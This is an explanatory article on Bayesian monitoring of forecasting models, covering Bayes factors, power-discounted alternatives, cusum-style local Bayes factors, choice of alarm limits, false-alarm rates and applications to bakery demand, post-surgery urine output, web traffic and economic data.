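Checking after every observation is harder to allow when forecasts reach more than one step ahead, because some outcomes are still unknown when the analyst stops. For forecasts two days ahead, Henzi and Ziegel multiply the values for odd and even days separately and average the two products. An analyst who stops today must also allow for the worst result from the forecast already made for tomorrow, so their rule requires a higher value before stopping.

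*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) faces the same difficulty when testing whether the probabilities in inflation forecasts match how often events occur. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) had developed e-values for this purpose in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*. The inflation study treats its results as a test that can be stopped at any time, but only for forecasts one step ahead. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on how large an e-value should be before they act on it, and suggests paying attention to a sustained rise even below a formal threshold.

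## How can one model be monitored when it has no rival?

A baker with only one forecasting model can still monitor it with Bayes factors, but needs something to use as the denominator. M1's density for today's demand can't serve as a warning by itself. A density of 0.004 per loaf is low for the forecast N(200, 100), which peaks at 0.040, but it is about the peak of N(200, 10,000).

West solved this problem in his 1986 paper. A suitable series of one-step forecast densities can serve as M2, as Oakley points out. M2 doesn't have to be a model that someone has built, given a prior and run over the whole record. The analyst can make each density from M1's current forecast, use it for one step and then discard it. *Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* calls this kind of alternative "purely synthetic".

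### Making an alternative from the working model

West's method, known as power discounting, starts from M1's prior for the hidden level θ just before the observation arrives. In the notation of Billio and colleagues, the alternative replaces this prior with

p_A(θ | D_{t-1}) ∝ p(θ | D_{t-1})^α,

where α is between 0 and 1 and the new curve is rescaled to have an area of 1. A power below 1 shrinks the differences in height along the curve. If M1 gives one level 100 times the density of another, the alternative with α = 1/2 gives it only 10 times the density. The peak stays where it was, but the curve becomes flatter and its tails become heavier.

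For a normal prior N(m, R), the power simply multiplies the exponent:

[exp{−(θ − m)²/(2R)}]^α = exp{−(θ − m)²/(2R/α)}.

The result is N(m, R/α), with the same centre and a larger variance. Adding the noise variance V gives the alternative forecast, N(m, R/α + V). In the bakery model with δ = 0.9, R is 7 and V is 63, so M1's forecast variance is 70. With α = 0.1, the alternative's variance is 7/0.1 + 63 = 133.

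This is the same operation as discounting, which divides the variance of the level by δ. The alternative is therefore M1 with its discount factor cut from δ to αδ for one step. Billio and colleagues note the further advantage that the analyst doesn't have to estimate how large outliers tend to be, which would be difficult because outliers are rare.

With other kinds of curve, the peak stays in place but the mean can move. A gamma density, often used for the rate behind a series of counts, has a long right tail, and raising the density to a power below 1 increases its mean. The network study instead lowers the discount factor in a way that gives its two forecasts for each count exactly the same mean.

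A simpler option is to widen the whole forecast, noise included. Let u be the forecast error divided by M1's forecast standard deviation. M1's forecast for u is then N(0, 1), and the alternative is N(0, k²) for some k above 1. This gives

H_t = k exp{−½u²(1 − 1/k²)},

which is the recurring example, 2 exp(−0.375u²), when k = 2. (Both densities are for the same u, so the reward for narrowness remains.)

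A wider alternative is useful when the analyst doesn't know what might go wrong, because a large error in either direction counts against M1. But it can't reveal that M1's forecasts are too wide. If demand became much steadier, the errors would be close to zero and H_t would stay near 2 every day, while the baker kept baking more spares than necessary. Detecting this would require a narrower alternative.

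To look for a sudden shift in level, the analyst can move the alternative's centre instead, from 0 to h. Dividing the two normal curves gives

H_t = exp(h²/2 − hu).

With h = 4, the factor is 1 at u = 2 and falls to 0.135 at u = 2.5. Because this alternative covers only positive shifts, an error of −3 gives a factor of about 485 million in favour of M1, and the analyst needs a second alternative centred on −h to detect a fall. *Detection of Structural Change in Dynamic Linear Models* (Menezes, 2022) presents a Python package that can monitor for both rises and falls. The slides print the formula with its sign reversed, which would make large positive errors count in favour of M1, but the factors in the program's output were computed with the correct sign.

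A level-shift alternative can respond much faster to errors that all have the same sign. Suppose demand is 1.5 standard deviations above the forecast every day. With k = 2, each day's factor is 0.86, and the product takes 14 days to fall below 0.135. With a level shift of h = 2, each factor is 0.37, and the product takes three days. The size of the shift matters a great deal, because with h = 4 the same errors would favour M1.

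An analyst can also compare the current model with several alternatives at once. Triantafyllopoulos describes a version that does this and adopts whichever one the Bayes factors favour.

### Finding the strongest recent evidence

Past successes can hide a new failure, so the monitor has to drop old evidence in M1's favour. The local Bayes factor L_t does this by taking the smallest windowed factor H_t(k) over all window lengths k.

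Calculating it doesn't require checking every window. A window of length 1 contains only H_t. Any longer window contains H_t and a window that ended at the previous step, so H_t(k) = H_t × H_{t−1}(k − 1). The smallest product is therefore either H_t alone or H_t times the smallest product from the previous step:

L_t = min{H_t, H_t × L_{t−1}} = H_t × min(1, L_{t−1}).

The run length l_t is the number of observations in the window that gives this minimum. If L_{t−1} is below 1, the earlier evidence makes the product smaller, so the window grows by one and l_t = l_{t−1} + 1. If L_{t−1} is 1 or more, the window restarts at the current observation and l_t = 1. The program stores only two numbers, however long the record is.

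Oakley works through an example with an alarm limit of 0.135 and a starting value of L_0 = 1:

| Step | H_t | L_t | l_t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | No concern |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | No concern |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | Some evidence against M1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 2 | Alarm; reset L to 1 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 | Some evidence against M1 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 2 | Some evidence against M1 |
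| 7 | 3 | 1.66 | 3 | Concern removed |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Some evidence against M1 |

Neither 0.4 nor 0.3 is low enough to trigger an alarm alone, but their product, 0.12, triggers one at step 4. The run length of 2 suggests that the trouble began at step 3. The cumulative factor for all four steps is 0.36, so including the first two factors would have prevented the alarm.

On the log scale, the rule adds up the evidence against M1 and restarts from zero whenever the total favours M1. Quality control engineers use the same idea in a cusum chart, which adds up deviations from a target. *A Bayesian decision approach to model monitoring and cusums* (1994) describes a one-sided cusum as essentially a series of sequential tests.

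Restarting loses the lifetime guarantee that Ville's inequality gives the cumulative factor, so L_t will eventually trigger an alarm even if the model is correct. In the recurring example with a limit of 0.135, any single error larger than 2.68 standard deviations triggers an alarm, and when M1 is right such errors occur about once in 136 steps. Gradual build-ups of smaller errors cause more false alarms. Harrison, who developed the monitoring scheme with West, later reported with Lai "unacceptable weaknesses" in several sequential monitors, including those based on the standard sequential test. Their paper, *Statistical process control and model monitoring* (1999), develops a monitor based on the losses that follow from each decision.

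### What to do after each observation

West and Harrison illustrated their automatic response with two applications. In the version that Oakley takes from their textbook, the analyst chooses an alarm limit τ and a run-length limit. After each observation, the program does the following:

1. Calculate H_t. If it is below τ, the observation may be an outlier or the start of a change. Leave it out of the update, widen the uncertainty about the hidden coefficients and reset the monitor.
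2. Otherwise, calculate L_t and l_t. If L_t is below τ, the last l_t observations together suggest that something has changed. Widen the uncertainty and reset the monitor.
3. If L_t is between τ and 1 but the run length has reached its limit, M1 may be drifting slowly away from the data. Respond as in step 2.
4. Otherwise, update M1 as usual and carry the evidence forward.

The run-length limit detects problems too mild to bring L_t down quickly. In the earlier case of demand 1.5 standard deviations above the forecast, L_t took 14 days to reach the alarm limit with the wider alternative. A run-length limit of 4 would give a warning on day 4.

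The run-length limit should apply only when L_t is below 1. Oakley includes this condition when first explaining the limit, but the step-by-step schemes in Oakley and in the network study omit it. An analyst who followed those schemes literally with a limit of 3 would raise an alarm at step 7 of Oakley's example, just after an observation that favoured M1 by 3 to 1.

Leaving out an observation has the same effect as giving it infinite noise. The share K of the error that enters the level becomes 0, so the posterior for the level equals the prior.

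The analyst can widen the uncertainty by adding drift variance or lowering the discount factor for one step. The estimated level doesn't change, because an alarm doesn't show which way the next observation will go. In the bakery model, cutting δ from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the variance of the level from 7 to 63, so the level then moves by half of the next forecast error instead of a tenth. When a model has several hidden coefficients, Oakley recommends widening only those that may have changed, unless the source of the change is completely unknown.

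The analyst can also act before any alarm. If the baker knows that a nearby competitor will close tomorrow, it makes sense to widen the forecast tonight.

### Why an outlier first looks like a change

One surprising observation isn't enough to tell an outlier from the start of a change, because both explanations fit it equally well. They differ only in their forecasts for the next observation. In Oakley's study, one patient's urine output jumped at hour 25. The forecasts for hour 26, converted from the study's logarithmic scale, were about 0.35 ml per kg of body weight if the jump was an outlier, 1.1 if the level had risen and 3.0 if output was now climbing. The actual output was about 0.35, so the jump was an outlier. Output jumped again at hour 71, and the next reading showed that this change was real.

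The automatic response is meant to work in either case. Suppose demand at the bakery rises from 200 to 240 loaves and stays there. The table leaves out random noise. It uses M1 with δ = 0.9, an alternative with four times the forecast variance, and a limit of 0.135. After an alarm, δ falls to 0.1 for one step.

| Day | Forecast without monitoring | Forecast with monitoring | Standard deviation with monitoring | H_t with monitoring | Response |
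|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 8 | 0.0004 | Leave out and widen |
| 2 | 204 | 200 | 12 | 0.02 | Leave out and widen |
| 3 | 208 | 200 | 28 | 0.91 | Update |
| 4 | 211 | 237 | 11 | 1.94 | Update |

The monitored model does slightly worse on days 2 and 3 because it has discarded two good observations. By day 4 it has almost caught up, while the unmonitored model's forecast is still 29 loaves too low. If the first day had been an outlier and demand had gone straight back to 200, the monitored forecast for day 2 would have been exactly right and the unmonitored one 4 loaves too high. The monitored forecasts would, however, have been wider for a few days.

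Menezes gives a simulated example with the same pattern. The series has a mean of 100 for 40 observations, 104 for the next 30 and 98 for the last 30, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The program raised alarms at steps 41 to 43 and 71 to 73, and labelled all six observations as potential outliers. It detected both changes immediately, but the labels were wrong, and each time it took three observations for the forecast to become wide enough to include the new level. The test was also easy, since the jumps were 8 and 12 times the standard deviation of the noise.

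### Monitoring traffic on a news website

*Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* applies the scheme to visitors moving between 22 sections of the Fox News website. The data are half-minute counts from two 50-minute periods on each of six days in 2015. Each flow has its own model and monitor, with an alarm limit of 0.1 and a run-length limit of 4. The working models have baseline discount factors between 0.9 and 0.99, and the alternatives use 0.1.

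One example follows visitors going from the homepage to the World section on the morning of 23 February. Traffic rose sharply between about minutes 23 and 25, and the program adjusted the model three times. It adjusted the model again at about 32.5 and 48 minutes because the run length had reached its limit, which suggested a gradual drift. Traffic from the homepage to the Science section was steadier, and the program made only two adjustments.

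The study describes the World example as rather extreme. The examples show that the model can adapt without human help, but they can't show how many alarms were false or how many changes the monitor missed, because nobody knows when visitors' behaviour changed.

False alarms matter more as the number of series grows. West describes the same kind of monitoring on a network of 237 nodes with more than 56,000 flows, and considers the extra calculation almost trivial. But if every model were correct and the false alarm rate matched the recurring example, a limit of 0.1 on H_t alone would produce more than 250 false alarms per time interval. An automatic response can handle that many, but a person could not investigate them all.

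### Urine output after heart surgery

Oakley's study tests whether a monitored model gives better warnings of kidney trouble. It uses hourly urine output from 3,370 adults who had heart surgery at the University Hospital of South Manchester between 2013 and 2017. Oakley used 981 of these patients to choose the model's settings and tested it on the other 2,389.

The aim was to predict severe oliguria, defined as urine output below 0.3 ml per kg per hour for six hours in a row. Waiting for six such readings could allow kidney damage. Each hour, the model therefore forecast the next six readings and classed the patient as high risk if the probability that all six would be below 0.3 was at least 80 per cent. The model has a hidden level and a hidden slope, so it can follow rising or falling output.

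Without monitoring, the model predicted far too many cases in the first day. Many patients produce little urine for a while as a normal response to surgery, and nobody knows in advance when this will end. Fluids and drugs can also raise output suddenly. A model that adapts slowly will keep forecasting low output after the patient has recovered.

Oakley then added a monitor with an alarm limit of 0.135 and an alternative three times as wide as the working forecast. (In the printed formula, this 3 is a ratio of variances, but the stated reason for choosing it only makes sense for a ratio of standard deviations.) The monitor also raised an alarm if L_t stayed below 1 for three hours. After an alarm, the discount factors for the level and slope fell to 0.12.

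The table gives the number of patients predicted to develop severe oliguria within 12 hours, and the number who did:

| Hours after admission | Patients still in intensive care | Actual cases | Predicted without monitoring | Predicted with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,947 | 61 | 153 | 82 |
| 24 | 1,694 | 57 | 91 | 61 |
| 36 | 1,137 | 51 | 40 | 44 |
| 48 | 909 | 54 | 46 | 48 |
| 72 | 545 | 35 | 30 | 30 |

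The improvement is large on the first day, when the excess at 12 hours falls from 92 patients to 21. It is small after that, and the predicted totals at 72 hours are the same.

Monitoring may not account for all of the improvement, because Oakley also raised the normal discount factor for the level from 0.8 to 0.9. A low factor suits sudden changes but makes forecasts too vague in quiet periods. A monitor handles the sudden changes, so the analyst can use a higher factor the rest of the time. The table is therefore a fair comparison of two complete forecasting systems. To isolate the monitor's effect, Oakley would also have needed results for an unmonitored model with a factor of 0.9 or a monitored one with 0.8.

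The study's response to outliers was also milder than the full scheme's, which leaves out a suspect reading by giving it infinite noise. Oakley kept the reading and lowered the discount factor for the noise variance from 0.95 to 0.8. With 20 degrees of freedom, an error four times the forecast's scale would then multiply the estimated noise variance by 1.88 instead of 1.75.

Matching totals also don't show that the model flagged the right patients. If it wrongly flagged 20 people and missed another 20, the total would still be correct. Oakley compares patients' outcomes only for the unmonitored model. Of the 202 patients that model classed as high risk, 18.3 per cent went on to need treatment such as dialysis, compared with 1.5 per cent of the other 2,187. The study therefore doesn't establish whether monitoring made the warnings for individual patients more accurate.

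Treatment makes even the totals hard to interpret. Doctors were already trying to restore patients' urine output. About 15 per cent of the high-risk group received diuretics, which increase urine output, within six hours before or after the model's warning. If treatment worked, a correct warning would count as a false alarm. Some of the apparent excess in the first day may therefore reflect patients who really were in danger.

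## How should the alternative and the alarm limit be chosen?

A monitor for a single model needs an alternative forecast and an alarm limit τ. Most of the examples so far used an alternative twice as wide as M1's forecast and a limit of 0.135. Both choices affect which failures the monitor detects and how often it raises a false alarm.

### The width of the alternative

With an alternative k times as wide as M1's forecast, an error of u standard deviations gives H_t = k exp{−½u²(1 − 1/k²)}. The table shows the effect of increasing k.

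| Alternative's standard deviation (k) | H_t for an error of 3 | Smallest error that brings H_t below 0.135 | Average log H_t if the true standard deviation is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 4.9 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 2.7 | −0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.6 | −0.68 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 2.9 | +0.32 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 3.6 | +2.61 |

If M1 is right, an error of 3 or more occurs about once in 370 steps. An error of 3 counts as strong evidence against M1 when the alternative has k = 3, but slightly favours M1 when k = 100, because the wider curve is so low that M1's density is higher even this far into its own tail. A large enough k makes any error favour M1. For an error of 5, a size M1 would reach less than once in a million steps, a k of 270,000 is enough.

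This is a form of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, in which a significance test rejects a hypothesis but the Bayes factor supports it. The test depends only on how badly the hypothesis fits the data, whereas the Bayes factor compares that fit with the alternative's, and a very vague alternative can fit even worse.

The last column matters most to someone who adds up evidence over time. If demand at the bakery becomes twice as variable, M1 is wrong, but an alternative with k = 10 is even worse, so the running evidence will increasingly favour M1. The same happens with any k above about 7. Evidence against M1 builds up fastest when k matches the true standard deviation.

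Setting k too low is safer than setting it too high. With k = 2, the evidence goes against M1 on average whether the true standard deviation is 1.5 or 3, but with k = 3 it favours M1 on average when the true value is 1.5. A baker who wants to know about any increase in the standard deviation of 50 per cent or more should therefore choose a k nearer to 1.5 than to 3.

### When the size of the failure is unknown

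Billio and colleagues examine the same problem for West's power discounting, in which α controls how much the alternative flattens M1's prior for the hidden level. At α = 1 the alternative forecast is identical to M1's, and as α approaches 0 it becomes infinitely wide. They prove that, under certain conditions, H_t crosses 1 at a single value of α. H_t is below 1 when α is larger than this value and above 1 when α is smaller, so the same observation can count as an outlier or not depending on α.

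In the bakery model with a level variance of 7 and a noise variance of 63, an error of three standard deviations gives an H_t of 0.88 with α = 0.75, 0.16 with α = 0.1 and 0.06 with α = 0.01. With α = 0.00001, H_t is 1.11. Billio and colleagues propose several ways to make H_t less dependent on α.

One is the minimum Bayes factor, the lowest H_t over a range of α. For the forecasts in the table, the lowest value occurs when k equals the size of the error, as long as the error is above 1. It is

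|u| exp{−½(u² − 1)},

or 0.055 for an error of 3. No normal alternative with the same centre could therefore turn that error into evidence stronger than 18 to 1 against M1. This makes the minimum useful as a limit on how strong the evidence could be. It is less suitable as a verdict, because it selects the alternative after seeing the observation. Every error above 1 counts against M1, and these make up 32 per cent of errors when M1 is right.

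Another proposal, the integrated Bayes factor, averages H_t over α using a beta density as weights, then subtracts 1 so that zero is neutral. A normalised version divides the result by its largest possible value. Because H_t grows without limit as α approaches 0, the average is infinite unless the weights there are tiny. If each observation is a table with p rows and n columns, the first parameter of the beta density must be above np/2, which is 1,250 for a 50 by 50 table. This makes the density so narrow that the average covers hardly any range of α. One of the two settings that Billio and colleagues use for such tables puts nearly all the weight on values of α between 0.68 and 0.72, and the other puts it near 0.30. The analyst still has to choose where to centre the density, and they acknowledge that the result depends strongly on this choice.

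Averaging the alternatives' densities would be better. A mixture of several alternatives is itself an alternative, and the Bayes factor against it is 1 divided by the average of 1/H_t. Suppose the baker gives equal weight to k = 2 and k = 100, and the error is 3. The average of H_t is 0.59, so including the useless k = 100 largely obscures the evidence from k = 2. The Bayes factor against the mixture is 0.13. With n equally weighted alternatives, this factor is never more than n times the smallest H_t, so a baker who is unsure about the width can mix a few values without losing much evidence.

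With the calibrated Bayes factor, the analyst sets limits using the distribution of H_t predicted before the observation arrives. For each α, the analyst finds a lower limit that H_t has only a small chance, such as 1 per cent, of falling below if M1 is right. The upper limit is as far above 1 as the lower limit is below it. The analyst chooses α so that H_t has a required probability of falling below the upper limit if the alternative is right. Values between the limits are inconclusive.

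In the simulations, this procedure gave α = 0.75 and an inconclusive region from 0.839 to 1.161. A factor of 0.839 would be barely worth mentioning on Jeffreys' scale, but it can still be statistically unusual, because with α = 0.75 the alternative is so similar to M1 that H_t seldom moves far from 1. The limits apply only to the model they were calculated for. In the bakery model with the same α, the 1 per cent limit would be 0.913.

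### Outliers in simulated and economic data

Billio and colleagues tested the calibrated factor on simulated series of 100 tables, with an outlier in the 80th. They ran 100 simulations for each type of outlier. In 30-by-10 tables, they changed between 6 and all 300 of the entries.

| Size of the change, in standard deviations | Detected when 6 entries change | Detected when all 300 change |
|---|---|---|
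| 1/30 | 22% | 78% |
| 1/15 | 44% | 98% |
| 1/5 | 78% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Scattered changes were easier to detect than changes in a block. At the smallest size, the method found 68 per cent of outliers with 100 scattered entries but 48 per cent of those with an 11 by 9 block. Detection was also better in tables of 50 by 50.

A change of only one-thirtieth of a standard deviation is detectable because the simulated entries are strongly correlated. Some combinations of them hardly vary, so a small change to such a combination stands out. The method also treats the correlations as known, so detection would probably be worse with real data, where the analyst has to estimate them.

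With no outlier, the factor fell below the lower limit about 2 per cent of the time, against a target of 1 per cent, and was inconclusive 93 per cent of the time. The study's measure of power is the probability that the factor falls below the upper limit when the alternative is true. This measure is misleading because it counts inconclusive results as successes. Even with no outlier, 95 per cent of the factors fell below the upper limit. The detection rates in the table don't have this problem, because they include only factors below the lower limit.

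The study then applied the method to three economic datasets. The first covers industrial production, prices and unemployment in a group of European countries, monthly from 2002 to 2022. With α = 0.75, the method flagged March to August 2020 and November 2020, during the pandemic. It also flagged October 2021, when unemployment changed sharply; March and April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine; and September and October 2022, when inflation was rising. (One passage gives 2020 for the start of the last two episodes, which must be a slip.) The method flagged March 2020 at every α tried, but at α = 0.054 it also flagged a run of months before February 2020.

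The second dataset contains the yearly trade between 27 countries. Every monitored year except 2016 showed evidence of an outlier. When nearly every year looks like an outlier, the model probably doesn't describe trade well. The third dataset contains weekly links between the volatilities of 50 large European companies. Its outliers occurred around changes from one level of volatility to another, including the week of 17 to 21 February 2020, when volatility went from low to high. Billio and colleagues conclude that these data need a model that allows regime switches.

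Matching alarms to known events is weak evidence of accuracy because it is easy to find an important event near almost any date. The datasets do show that the method can process large tables quickly and that the choice of α can change the conclusion in practice.

### The local Bayes factor as a quality-control chart

Known results about cusum charts can help with the choice of alarm limit, because the local Bayes factor L_t is a cusum on the log scale. Write W_t for −log L_t. The rule for updating L_t then becomes

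W_t = max(0, W_{t−1}) − log H_t,

and the monitor raises an alarm when W_t rises above −log τ, which is 2 for τ = 0.135. E. S. Page introduced charts of this kind in 1954. If the alternative is a rise of h standard deviations, −log H_t equals h(u − h/2). The chart then adds up how far each error exceeds half the shift.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that, among all monitors with at least a given average time to a false alarm, this version of the chart has the shortest average delay under the least favourable history before the change. *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure* (Ritov, 1990) proves this by showing that the chart is the optimal Bayesian decision rule for a particular process that generates the time of the change.

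The result assumes independent observations and known densities before and after the change. The guarantee does not hold if the baker guesses the wrong alternative or uses a model that adapts to the change, as dynamic linear models do.

### How often the monitor raises a false alarm

If M1 is right, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/τ. This result is classical, and Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) give a short general proof in *E-detectors*. The proof is easiest to follow as a story about gambling.

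Suppose a new gambler arrives each morning, stakes £1 against M1 and leaves all the money in the game. On day t, every gambler's money is multiplied by 1/H_t. If M1 is right, 1/H_t has an expected value of 1, so the game is fair. By the time of the alarm on day T, the gamblers have staked £T in total, so their expected total wealth equals the expected value of T. The alarm sounds when the product of the H_t over some recent window falls to τ or below, so the gambler who arrived at the start of that window then has at least £1/τ. The expected value of T is therefore at least 1/τ.

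The proof assumes that M1's density for each observation, given the past, is correct and that the analyst chooses the alternative before seeing that observation. The observations don't have to be independent.

For τ = 0.135, the lower bound on the average time to a false alarm is only 7.4 steps. The actual average is typically much longer, because the successful gambler usually ends up with well over £1/τ and the others still have some money. With the running example's forecasts, N(0, 1) and N(0, 4), it is about 85 steps, so a baker who forecasts daily would get about four false alarms a year.

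The average also depends heavily on the alternative. With the same limit, it is about 39 steps for an alternative one standard deviation above M1 and about 1,000 for one a tenth of a standard deviation above it. Xie and colleagues plot a simulated example of the smaller shift, which begins at step 500. A limit of 0.135 gave no false alarm and detected the shift after 60 steps, which was somewhat lucky, since the average delay with that limit is about 250 steps. A limit of 0.37 gave a false alarm at step 112.

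The next table shows the tradeoff for a shift of one standard deviation, with approximate averages.

| Alarm limit τ | Guaranteed average time to a false alarm | Actual average time | Average delay in detecting the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 7.4 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 55 | 5.0 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 118 | 6.4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 630 | 9.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 6,400 | 14.1 |

Dividing the limit τ by ten makes false alarms roughly ten times rarer and adds only about 4.6 steps to the delay. The added delay is small because the log evidence needed for an alarm grows with the logarithm of 1/τ, and each step after the shift adds 0.5 to the log evidence on average. Someone who gets too many false alarms at a limit of 0.135 can therefore lower it a long way without making the monitor much slower.

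The tradeoff is similar for the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which tracks the gamblers' total wealth instead of the wealth of the most successful one. Its average time to a false alarm grows in proportion to the limit on total wealth. In *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes*, Gordon and Pollak (1997) show that, under certain conditions, the ratio of this time to the limit stays the same even if the analyst doesn't know a basic feature of M1, such as its mean. According to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009), an earlier analysis of small drifts found that the cusum was faster at detecting changes at the very start of monitoring and Shiryaev–Roberts was faster at detecting changes long afterwards.

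### Why a false alarm always comes in the end

With the recurring forecasts and a limit of 0.135, a single large error can trigger an alarm at any step, however well M1 has done before, so the chance of never having a false alarm is zero. The chance of having none in a year of daily monitoring is about 1 in 70.

Restarting lets the monitor respond to a late change as quickly as to an early one. Shin and colleagues show that an analyst can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm by weighting the possible starting dates so that the weights sum to at most 1. In the gambling story, later gamblers receive smaller stakes.

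The drawback is a detection delay that grows with time. If the gambler who arrives on day t receives £1/[t(t + 1)], the stakes add up to £1. Evidence for a change on day 365 must then be about 134,000 times stronger than if that day's gambler had started with £1. For a shift of one standard deviation, this adds about 24 days to the delay. That may be acceptable if a false alarm would shut down a hospital ward, but hardly if it would only widen a bakery's forecast for a few days.

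### Setting the limit from costs

The costs of mistakes provide another way to choose the limit. Ross (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, gives a simple rule for a single decision. The analyst should raise an alarm when the probability that all is well falls below

cost of a missed failure / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed failure).

In terms of the Bayes factor, this gives

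τ = (cost of a missed failure / cost of a false alarm) × (prior odds that M1 has failed).

Suppose an unnecessary response costs the baker £20, a missed failure costs £200, and the chance that M1 has failed is 1 per cent. The limit is then 10 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.10. If both mistakes cost the same, the limit is about 0.01.

Ross warns that a baker who follows this rule decides each day as if it were the last. Waiting until tomorrow loses a day's sales but provides another observation, and the best policy depends on both. A fixed limit on the probability also doesn't guarantee a particular rate of false alarms, so Ross chooses the limit by simulation. The computer generates many future records in which nothing goes wrong, allowing for uncertainty about M1's parameters, and the analyst picks the limit that gives an acceptable share of false alarms over a fixed period.

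Harrison and his colleagues had already connected costs with cusums. *A Bayesian decision approach to model monitoring and cusums*, by Harrison and Veerapen, starts from the decision about a normal mean and extends the approach to dynamic models. Quality engineers sometimes lay a V-shaped mask over a plot of the cumulative sum and raise an alarm if an earlier point falls outside its arms. The distance from the latest point to the tip of the V had lacked a clear meaning, and the paper explains it as the amount of information in the prior, expressed as a number of equivalent observations.

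Harrison and Lai reduce the costs to two numbers, which they call "indifference qualities". For most applications, the resulting rule is a cusum of some function of the observations, and in many common cases it is the cusum engineers already use. The decision approach therefore often changes how the analyst chooses the settings more than the monitor itself. It can also cover several diagnoses at once, with separate costs for confusing an outlier with a change in level, variance or correlation.

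Harrison and Lai also warn against the usual approximations for the average time to an alarm, which are based on Abraham Wald's work on sequential tests. These approximations assume that the evidence reaches the limit exactly, but it usually overshoots. For a shift of one standard deviation and τ = 0.135, one such approximation gives an average of 9 steps to a false alarm instead of 39. An analyst who relied on it would choose a limit that is much too strict.

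### Charts that learn while they monitor

The false-alarm figures above assume that M1's parameters are known. A medical laboratory that has just opened a new batch of chemicals doesn't know them yet and can't wait for a long trial period. Self-starting charts estimate the parameters and test for changes at the same time.

*Predictive Control Charts (PCC)* (Bourazas, Kiagias and Tsiamyrtzis, 2021) uses the predictive distribution to look for outliers in short records. For lasting changes, *Predictive ratio CUSUM (PRC)* (Bourazas, Sobas and Tsiamyrtzis, 2023) compares M1's predictive density with the density that would result if a parameter moved by a specified amount, such as a rise of one standard deviation in the mean, and adds up the log factors in a cusum. It differs from West's monitor mainly in its alternative, which describes a particular failure instead of a general loss of accuracy.

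They compared the two methods, along with an older self-starting cusum, on simulated records of 50 observations with a change at observation 11, 26 or 41. They set the limits so that each method had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over the whole record. The predictive ratio cusum detected the most changes. West's monitor detected the fewest, except when the standard deviation of normal data increased. In that case it was identical to the predictive ratio cusum, because both used a wider alternative with the same centre.

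The comparison favours the predictive ratio cusum because it was set in advance to detect the kind of change that occurred. A follow-up, *Design and properties of the predictive ratio cusum (PRC) control charts* (2023), tested the methods with some of the assumptions deliberately made false. When the methods were set to detect a change in the mean but the variance changed instead, West's monitor did best. The predictive ratio cusum still did better than the others when the mean moved by more or less than expected.

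Data with heavier tails than a normal distribution gave West's monitor far too many false alarms but had little effect on the new method. Whether such alarms are false is partly a matter of definition, because heavy tails are a real failure of a normal forecast and a wide alternative is meant to detect them. An analyst who cares only about the mean will regard them as false, but one who needs accurate forecast ranges may not. Positive correlation between successive observations was a problem for the predictive ratio cusum too, raising its false alarm rate far above 5 per cent.

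The follow-up sets alarm limits by simulation where it can. In one example, a laboratory made 21 measurements of a blood-clotting protein after changing its chemicals. It ran one chart for rises and one for falls, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over the 21 measurements, which corresponds to a limit of τ = 0.024. The chart for rises gave an alarm at the eighth measurement and suggested that the change had begun at the fifth. When a suitable simulation isn't possible, the researchers recommend τ = 0.01, based on Jeffreys' boundary for "decisive" evidence. That boundary doesn't fix a false alarm rate for a chart that keeps restarting, so it is best used as they use it, only until the prior contains enough information to switch to a simulated limit.

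Self-starting charts have a limited time to detect a change, because M1 gradually adapts to the new level. The bakery model with δ = 0.9 has the same difficulty. Suppose demand rises permanently by one standard deviation, and the alternative is a rise of exactly that size. Without random noise, the first error is 1 and each later error is 10 per cent smaller than the one before. The evidence against M1 grows for seven days and then shrinks, because by then the forecast has adjusted by more than half of the rise. L_t falls no lower than 0.18, so a limit of 0.135 would never raise an alarm, although in practice noise would sometimes push L_t below the limit. A missed alarm does less harm here because the forecast is already correcting itself, but it matters to anyone who needs to know that something changed.

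*Self-Starting Shiryaev (3S)* (Tsiamyrtzis and Bourazas, 2025) proposes a self-starting version of another Bayesian method, which calculates the probability that a change has already happened. This version can also use prior information in place of a trial period.

### Monitoring without exact forecast densities

The bound of 1/τ assumes that M1's densities are exactly right until the change. Shin and colleagues extend it to cases where the analyst can state only a limited property of the data, such as an average below a certain value. Their e-detector is a running measure whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of steps taken. If the analyst raises an alarm when it reaches 1/τ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/τ, by the same argument as before. The analyst builds an e-detector by starting a new e-process at every step and taking either the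 sum or the largest of them.

Their example uses the margin by which the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team won or lost each game from 2010 to 2018. After the team's poor first season, the researchers treated an average margin of −1 point or worse as normal and looked for an improvement to more than +1. They assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points. With a limit that guaranteed an average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

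With so few assumptions, the analyst usually can't simulate what happens when nothing has changed, and so can't find a less strict limit than 1/τ. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend using the sum rather than the maximum in such cases. The sum is never smaller than the maximum, so it reaches the same limit at least as soon, with the same guarantee.

The approach also works for comparing forecasters. An analyst could restart the e-processes of Henzi and Ziegel at every step to detect when a rival begins to outperform the forecaster in use. The false alarm guarantee would then cover the current forecasts even if they are imperfect, as long as they are at least as good as the rival's. This monitor would probably detect a change more slowly than a cusum with the correct densities.

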